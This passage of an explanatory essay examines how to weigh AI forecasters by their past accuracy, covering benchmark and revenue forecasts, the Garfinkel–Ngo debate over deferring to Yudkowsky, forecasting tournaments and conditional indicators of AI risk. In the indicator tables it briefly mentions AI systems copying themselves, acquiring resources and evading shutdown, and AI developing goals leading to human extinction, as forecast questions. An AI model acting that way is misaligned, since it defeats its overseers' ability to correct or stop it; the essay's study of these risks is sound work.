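| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two test-score forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute study expected FrontierMath scores of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI had passed both scores by September 2026. Even AI 2027, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

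Not every error was in the same direction. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So the review supports giving less weight to people who were sceptical about AI's future capabilities, but it provides much less reason to discount people who doubted that AI would quickly change the economy.

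Todd says readers would have done well to assume that anything company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits that range if it covers only Anthropic. Todd calls the leaders only a little too optimistic. That is fair for a six-month forecast but not for their longer-range ones, where taking three times as long would add years.

Readers can correct for a consistent delay, as they can for poor calibration, instead of giving the forecaster less weight. If events reliably take twice as long as a forecaster predicts, doubling the predicted times makes those forecasts more useful than forecasts that are early or late at random.

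The review is a limited source of weights because most of the forecasts it compares are single values, which the multiplication rule can't use directly. Its results are also far from independent. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so several of them were too low for the same reason and count as rather few separate errors. Todd had also underestimated how quickly scores can grow from a low base, where going from 2% to 4% may take at least as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

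The rule can be applied where groups did give probabilities. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. After AI won gold, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should have given about 21% of the weight to the superforecasters and 79% to the experts on questions of that type.

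### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Another set of forecasts gives a less one-sided result. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. They forecast where several measures would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

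| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
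| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were very close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, so they were unusually interested in AI. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, the respondents expected only about half the revenue the companies reached. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even with a better starting figure of $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling in a year that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

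Among the forecasters, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of results therefore gave readers almost no reason to shift trust from one group to the other on questions about the 2030s.

Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AI able to do everything people do is decades away. Epoch AI suggests that he and Lifland disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much progress the scores represent. When two forecasters expect the same near-term results, no number of those results can show which of them is right.

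The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.117, compared with 0.125 for a forecaster who said 50% each time. A reader who started with equal weights on the two would finish with 48% on the median respondent and 52% on the other forecaster. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody can score that question.

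### The researchers who said 2054

AI researchers made the largest timing error in Todd's review. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers says the first was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so many people have treated these forecasts as the view of the field. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the December 2024 survey. Their median forecast was that in about 2054 AI would solve an unsolved maths problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

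The rule adjusts a forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, so an error of 28 years need not disqualify them. A researcher who spread a 50% chance evenly over the 30 years to 2054 would have given about 3% to a solution by the end of 2026. A rival with a median of 2040 who spread the chance in the same way would have given about 6%. If they had started with equal weights, the researcher would now have about 35% and the rival 65%. The shift is modest, even though the rival's median was 14 years closer, because both thought such an early solution very unlikely. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance to a solution by December 2027.

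Few people expected anything like this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecasts about mathematics should now get more weight relative to Marcus's, but Schmidt gave no probability, and one success does not show how many of his other bold predictions failed.

Other experts had given AI a better chance, but with a later deadline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Between an expert who said 81% and one who said 30%, the first should now get 73% of the weight. But because the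 deadline was 2040, an expert who expected a solution in 2027 gets the same credit as one who expected it in 2039.

These weights matter because the experts disagree so much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between people accounts for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

The researchers' error should only partly reduce a reader's trust in their other forecasts. AI also beat Greenblatt's expectations on easily checked tasks, which include mathematics, so the researchers may have been less wrong about other kinds of work. Their general forecasts have been unstable, though. The median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that rewording a question substantially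 changes the answers. A reader might reasonably give the survey less weight on dates but still use it to learn which risks researchers worry about.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Surveys at least ask many people the same question, but readers more often have to decide how far to trust one prominent person, whose past claims are scattered over decades and rarely include probabilities. In June 2022, a dispute broke out over how far to trust Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone. He had recently begun to write as though this outcome was virtually certain.

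In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk this century in the low-to-mid single digits, as a percentage. The post lists six reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's judgment:

| Date | What Yudkowsky did | Garfinkel's assessment |
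|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | Failed |
| 2001 | Expected a small team to build AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| 2008 | Expected a few insights and little computing power to produce a sudden leap in AI | Unresolved, but looks overconfident |
| Early 2010s | Thought the chance of catastrophe was around 50% | Higher than the arguments of the time justified |
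| 2016 | Relied on arguments from utility theory about how advanced AI would behave | Weak, if later critics are right |
| Up to 2022 | Did not publicly take account of this record, as far as Garfinkel knew | A reason for less trust now |

Only two of these are resolved predictions. The rest are judgments about whether Yudkowsky was more confident than the arguments allowed, and a reader who finds the arguments stronger will disagree. Garfinkel also described the examples as cherry-picked, and defended this by saying that Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to successful predictions. A list of failures is useful to readers who have heard only about the successes, but they still can't use it to decide how much weight to give his forecasts, because combining selected failures with selected successes doesn't produce a representative sample.

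The list also leaves out how rival forecasters did. The 2008 entry comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected computing power and data to play a larger role than Yudkowsky did. Garfinkel says later progress fits Hanson's side better, but adds in a footnote that Hanson praised Cyc, a project that was very different from modern AI and now looks like a dead end. A fair comparison of the two men would count both errors.

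Several people objected to the nanotechnology example because Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and had since disowned that early work. One compared it to digging up someone's school essays. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then help found an organisation to deal with it. The old forecast also closely resembled the new one, but was about a different technology. This disagreement is about the exponent in the weighting rule. A forecast made 23 years ago deserves a low exponent, but zero seems too low when the later claim has the same form.

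Research on ordinary forecasting questions gives some support to Garfinkel's sixth point. Atanasov and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions and found that low-skill forecasters tended to re-enter their original number or to make infrequent, large revisions. They suggest using such patterns to identify good forecasters when there is little record of accuracy. How someone responds to a miss can therefore be evidence of their skill, in addition to the miss itself. The evidence about Yudkowsky is limited, though, because Garfinkel had not read all of his writing and was judging by what it seemed to leave out.

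### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but strongly disagreed with the conclusion. Ngo wrote that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most other people never made big claims, often because they lacked the early insights, so they have no comparable list of errors.

Ngo mainly argued that people should consult others for ideas more than for probabilities. There are so many possible ideas about the future of AI that the hard part is finding the ones worth taking seriously, and Ngo thought Yudkowsky had been exceptionally good at this. Over the previous decade, many people working to reduce large-scale risks had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views, which Ngo considered better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. This evidence is weaker than Ngo thought if they moved because they trusted Yudkowsky,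 since their agreement would then add little to his own opinion.

Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily give unusually reliable probabilities. By 2022 most people in that community already took the risk seriously, so they needed to know whether it was 5% or 99%.

The weight matters a great deal when forecasts are far apart. One participant guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was about 95%. Pooling that with a forecast of 5% gives 50% if the weights are equal, and 35% if Yudkowsky's weight falls to one third. The same change in weight moved A and B's pooled forecast by only seven points.

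Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, argued that the difference between a 95% and a 99.99% chance of an AI catastrophe affects real decisions. A funder choosing between preventing pandemics and preventing an AI catastrophe has to use some estimate of that chance, because preventing human extinction in a pandemic is worth much less if AI will kill everyone anyway. The pandemic work keeps half its value if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, one twentieth if it is 95%, and one ten-thousandth if it is 99.99%.

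Ngo thought the difference would be far smaller after correcting for overconfidence. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% confident in a few key claims and everyone else gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

which is only about twice the 10% that a reader would get by ignoring Yudkowsky. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI research. Shah objected that what matters is the comparison between two uses of money, and that this can differ by much more than the probability of one claim.

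Ngo was right that readers should correct for a source's known bias before discarding the source. But to know how large the correction should be, they need a record of the forecaster's probabilities and outcomes, which neither side had. Without one, halving the forecaster's probabilities is a guess. If a forecaster's 90% claims come true 10% of the time, halving 90% to 45% still leaves the estimate far too high.

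### What Garfinkel conceded

Garfinkel later accepted that the post did not adequately support its central claim. It set Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights against a poor record, but barely explained how to weigh them. In hindsight, Garfinkel would have either defended the conclusion more fully or presented the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

Garfinkel also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. He had used the ones that came to mind after he read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. When he realised that more thought might turn up better predictions as well, he dropped the claim that the examples were representative. He would also have added caveats to the utility theory example, or cut it, because commenters had suggested a more favourable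 reading.

Garfinkel still thought that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that the first person to develop an idea is not necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory may not be the best person to ask whether it did. Pioneers have thought about their subject for longest, but they may also be attached to it, and some may have been early because they were overconfident. All else being equal, Garfinkel would still defer somewhat more to pioneers.

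These concessions narrow the disagreement. Both men thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, and both thought his arguments were worth reading. Garfinkel's evidence is a good reason not to adopt a figure near 100% on Yudkowsky's authority, but it does not show that Yudkowsky's views deserve only average weight.

### Weighing advice instead of probabilities

A month after the dispute, Ngo proposed a general alternative in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). The idea is to judge a worldview, meaning a person's or school's whole way of seeing a subject, by the quality of its advice. The reader works out what each worldview would recommend, then combines the recommendations, for instance by giving each worldview a share of the budget and control over the decisions that matter most from its perspective.

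One reason is that pooling separate probabilities can produce a view that nobody holds. Ngo's example is a student deciding how much effort to put into applying to MIT. One adviser thinks the student will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another thinks the student has almost no chance but would be happy there. With invented numbers:

| | Chance of getting in | Chance of being happy there | Chance of both |
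|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second adviser | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Each column averaged | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Multiplying the two averages | – | – | 25% |

Both advisers would tell the student not to put much effort into applying, but if the student averages their answers to each question separately, the student will conclude that the chance of a good result is 25%. Pooling their estimates of the final outcome directly gives 9% and avoids the problem. Ngo grants this, but thinks people usually pool question by question, and that final outcomes are hard to compare when advisers have different values.

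Ngo treats overconfidence as a minor fault. Someone who is 90% sure that a technology will arrive within a decade and someone who is 50% sure will probably both recommend working on it. A person who rejects every extreme claim will usually be right, but may miss the few cases that matter most. Ngo therefore gives more credit for predictions that were new and roughly correct than for precise calibration. Ngo also worries that if everyone adjusts their figure towards other people's before reporting it, the same opinions will circulate and nobody will develop their own.

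This is good advice for someone choosing what to study or which research to fund, where several approaches can go ahead at once. It helps less when someone has to set a single number, such as an insurance premium or the chance of a catastrophe in an official risk assessment. Advice is also harder to grade than predictions, as Ngo admits, because people follow only some of it and never see how the rest would have turned out.

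The approach still needs weights. As Shah pointed out, if a worldview's share of the budget falls from 50% to 30%, a fifth of the money moves elsewhere. Ngo expects that in practice people will mostly set those shares using past predictions as a stand-in for the quality of a worldview's advice. A worldview should then lose some of its share if its failed prediction would have led people to act badly, and much less if they would have done the same thing anyway.

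## What short-run accuracy reveals about long-range forecasts

Weighting forecasters by their past predictions makes sense only if people who are accurate about the next few years also tend to be better judges of the next few decades. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether they are. Superforecasters and experts forecast the chance of disasters by 2100 as well as dozens of near-term events, and could earn money by persuading each other.

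According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds. If one group had turned out to be clearly better at forecasting, readers would have had a reason to prefer its estimate.

### The tournament's near-term results

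By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
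| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If the results were perfectly correlated, the ratio would be only about 2.8 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, so the evidence on AI still favours the experts.

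They did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

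Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored far lower, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Individual participants had failed to beat the no-change and trend rules. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

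The institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accurate forecasters were not consistently either more or less worried about the long run than the inaccurate ones.

### What a correlation near zero can show

Superforecasters were no more accurate in the tournament, so its results don't make the 1% extinction figure more credible on the grounds that they are better at forecasting. The most accurate participants also didn't share a particular view of the risk.

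Skill may carry over to long horizons even if short-run accuracy is uncorrelated with beliefs about 2100. The institute could only correlate accuracy with those beliefs, because nobody yet knows which of them are accurate. Suppose the right answer is 3%, and skilled forecasters all say 3%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and the other half say 5%. Skill then carries over perfectly, but its correlation with the forecast is zero. The best forecasters would differ from the rest by agreeing more closely, not by having a higher or lower average.

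Luck can also hide a real link. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) argues that even 100 questions are too few to reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy. Suppose that every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A poor forecaster says 30% or 70% at random and has an expected score of 0.29. The poor forecaster beats the perfect one about 2% of the time over 100 questions and 13% of the time over 38. If 20 such poor forecasters enter, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 30% over 100 questions and 94% over 38. The tournament's 38 questions were enough to separate its participants from the general public, but the difference between those two groups was very large.

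A noisy score weakens any correlation with it:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If that share was 30%, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.22. With 169 people, correlations above about 0.15 are statistically significant, so the tournament would probably have detected this one.

But the participants were also unusually similar in skill, which weakens correlations further. If skill varied half as much among them as in a wider population, a correlation of 0.4 in that population would be about 0.21 among them. Luck would then reduce it to about 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

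The accuracy score combines questions on bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI, so a participant who understood AI well but misjudged the price of hydrogen would look average. A score for the AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but it would depend on even fewer questions, and those questions are closely related.

Skill seems to last from one set of short-range questions to the next. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu use two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify skilled forecasters, and describe a growing body of research in which people with very accurate records tend to stay accurate. It would be odd if this ability disappeared completely at some particular horizon, though the research can't show how quickly it fades.

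### Long-range beliefs that short questions never touched

Readers might not have known whom to believe about AI even with a perfect measure of short-run skill, because the two sides mostly disagreed about other things. In a follow-up study in April and May 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

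Over eight weeks, participants looked for the questions whose answers would change their minds the most, most of them resolving by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of around 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, seemed to matter less.

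Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would happen after that, including whether AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

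The same pattern appears in the larger tournament. A commenter on the institute's announcement quotes its finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the people most and least concerned about AI. So the experts' better forecasts of test scores give them only a little extra credibility on extinction, because a person could have been right about MATH and wrong about whether advanced AI would want to harm anyone.

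Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. But the same pattern would appear if the worried participants sincerely held different premises about advanced AI, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. The sceptics also faced just as little risk of embarrassment from their forecasts for 2100.

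More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't. Even the larger ratio would mainly bear on forecasts of the speed of AI progress, and the institute leaves open how much accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in forecasts about 2100.

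### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Older forecasts offer a more direct test because we now know their long-range outcomes. Tetlock and colleagues asked about nuclear weapons in 1988 and 1997, and in 1997 they also asked which countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Forecasters estimated the chance of each outcome within 5, 10 and 25 years. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. Many of the chances were very small, and 65% of all answers were zero.

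In 1988, 4 of the 13 forecasters counted as nuclear specialists because much of their careers had involved the subject. In 1997, 11 of 34 counted as nuclear specialists and 9 of 34 as border specialists because they had written about those subjects. The others were highly educated generalists.

| | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
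| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Generalists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists clearly outperformed the generalists, and not because they predicted danger everywhere. Specialists in borders had no advantage over generalists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of border changes. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. All three tested weapons on roughly that schedule. This example is hand-picked, but the forecasts suggest that many specialists reasoned similarly.

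The results somewhat support the idea that short-range skill carries over to longer ranges. Forecasts lost accuracy more slowly on the subject where specialists already had an advantage at short range. But this compares only two subjects, and the nuclear result depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects, such as national borders, to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI has been changing much faster. They warn against drawing sweeping conclusions.

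### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Error grew with distance on both subjects, by about 0.002 Brier points per year for nuclear status and 0.005 for borders. Part of this would have happened even if the forecasters had been equally skilled at every horizon. More countries change status in 25 years than in five, and outcomes are harder to predict when fewer of them are "no change". The nuclear forecasts show how much this matters:

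| | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the country's status changed | 1 of 42 | 5 of 42 |
| Brier score from knowing only the base rate | 0.023 | 0.105 |
| Specialists' Brier score | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The specialists' score got worse, but their lead over the base rate grew from almost nothing to about half of the possible improvement. Only one change occurred in five years, so they had little room to beat the base rate over that period. On borders, the 25-year score was about 0.15, compared with 0.174 for the base rate, an improvement of about a seventh. Lower accuracy at longer horizons can therefore mean that forecasters know less about the distant future, that the questions are harder, or both.

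Comparing different questions can even make long-range forecasts look more accurate than short-range ones. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where people record their own predictions. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. The long-range forecasts probably scored better because people asked easier questions about the distant future. Anyone studying the effect of distance should compare forecasts of the same event made at different times, or at least compare each forecast with a baseline.

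PredictionBook users also overestimated how often things would happen, especially at long range. Rethink Priorities fitted a rough correction that lowers a 70% forecast to 64% for events less than a year away and to 49% for events more than five years away. Rethink Priorities advises against taking the exact numbers seriously, and the correction would have made the tournament's AI forecasts worse because they were already too low.

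Some accounts of Tetlock's earlier research exaggerate how fast accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. People often cite his 2005 book as evidence that expert predictions are little better than chance five years out. Open Philanthropy checked the published scores and found that the difference in accuracy between forecasts one to two years ahead and those mostly three to five years ahead was smaller than that claim suggests.

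### When good forecasters agree about the distant future

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| By | Nuclear specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
| 2022 | 11% | 18% |
| 2047 | 29% | 30% |
| 2097 | 40% | 42% |

No one did so by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But giving them more weight for this will barely change a reader's forecast for 2097, because the two groups' forecasts for that year hardly differ.

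After removing the years that have passed, the specialists' figures imply an 18/89, or 20%, chance of nuclear use by 2047, while the generalists' imply 12/82, or 15%. The specialists now have the higher forecast, even though they were right to worry less about the first 25 years. The difference is too small to take seriously, since these are averages of rough answers from 34 people, but it shows that a good record on early dates doesn't necessarily support the lower long-range forecast.

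The record could easily have been different. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had an average Brier score of 0.85 on these questions, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

People who considered deterrence fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.77 for the 100-year forecast. But views on deterrence had no correlation with forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, so the results of those questions could not show who was right about deterrence, however many resolved.

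### A test of relevance

Before letting a near-term result change their trust in a long-range forecast, readers can ask two questions:

1. Does the near-term outcome share a cause with the long-range claim?
2. Do the rival views give that outcome clearly different probabilities?

The result should have little effect unless the answer to both questions is yes. If the long-range claim is about AI, the price of hydrogen fails the first question. Scores on AI benchmarks usually pass it, because the same improvements in AI drive both the scores and the long-range outcome, but they often fail the second.

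Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025) brings together people behind AI 2027 and their best-known opponents, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the leading companies' recent technical reports, but they disagreed about what this would mean. The AI 2027 group treated some of the benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that high scores would not make the underlying work easy to automate, and they expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

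In July 2025, some of the authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They even agreed about a likely weakness. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Success or failure at that task would do little to show who was right.

Suppose a reader considers the fast and gradual views equally likely. With invented probabilities, the test works like this:

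| Near-term outcome | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the gradual view | Belief in the fast view if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on a set of benchmarks | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| AI reliably books flights by the end of 2029 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Within two years of automating its own research, a company has AI that matches experts in most other fields | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

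The third outcome is the most informative because it concerns the main dispute. The AI 2027 group expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think building such general AI requires slow feedback from the real world. They have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so automated research alone would count somewhat against them.

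Whether a question distinguishes two views can change as their forecasts change. In November 2025, both sides thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought that AI able to automate all white-collar work might well exist before 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor still consider that very unlikely, we will learn much more about the two views from the next year or two than we could from benchmark scores.

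## Scoring long-range forecasts before the outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until 2100, and for some forecasts even waiting would not work. Suppose a firm asks its staff for the chance that it will go bankrupt this quarter and pays them for accuracy when the quarter ends. Lehmann points out that the staff should answer zero whatever they believe, because the firm will not pay them if it goes bankrupt. A prize for forecasting human extinction would have the same flaw.

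Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes they can score now. They can check whether forecasters respond to early evidence as they said they would, how well forecasters predict other people's forecasts, or how close a forecast is to a crowd's estimate. Each method is useful only to the extent that the substitute is linked to the real outcome.

### Saying in advance what an indicator would mean

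Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a 40% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. The forecaster would go up to 35% if the sign appears and down to 10% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. If 2030 passes without the sign, the forecaster has already agreed to halve the long-range forecast. A sceptic can make the same kind of commitment:

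| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign by 2030 | 40% | 10% | – |
| Chance of catastrophe, now | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| If the sign appears | 35% | 11% | 24 points |
| If it does not | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

Each forecaster expects the other to move closer to their own view. The worried forecaster's probabilities imply that the sceptic's forecast will average 5%, leaving a gap of 15 points. The sceptic's probabilities imply that the worried forecaster's will average 12.5%, leaving a gap of 10.5 points.

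In 2030 a grader can score the 40% and 10% forecasts in the usual way. The forecasts for 2100 will still be unscored, so the method tests how well people predict the indicator and whether they revise their forecasts as they said they would, but not whether they were right about what the indicator implies for 2100.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster who thinks a mandate saves lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one.

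Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe wave would kill 300,000 people and the mild one 100,000. A mandate prevents a tenth of the deaths, and the government would impose one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The forecaster should then expect 234,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 140,000 if there isn't. To learn the mandate's own effect, one has to ask about imposing it immediately, with everything else equal.

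### Indicators that worried and sceptical forecasters chose

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 study, which relied on conditional forecasts from 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for useful indicators. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them and an hour on each of four more carefully worded questions.

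These are the groups' median answers for five of the indicators, with "risk" meaning the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Indicator by 2030 | Worried: chance of yes | Worried: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
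| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

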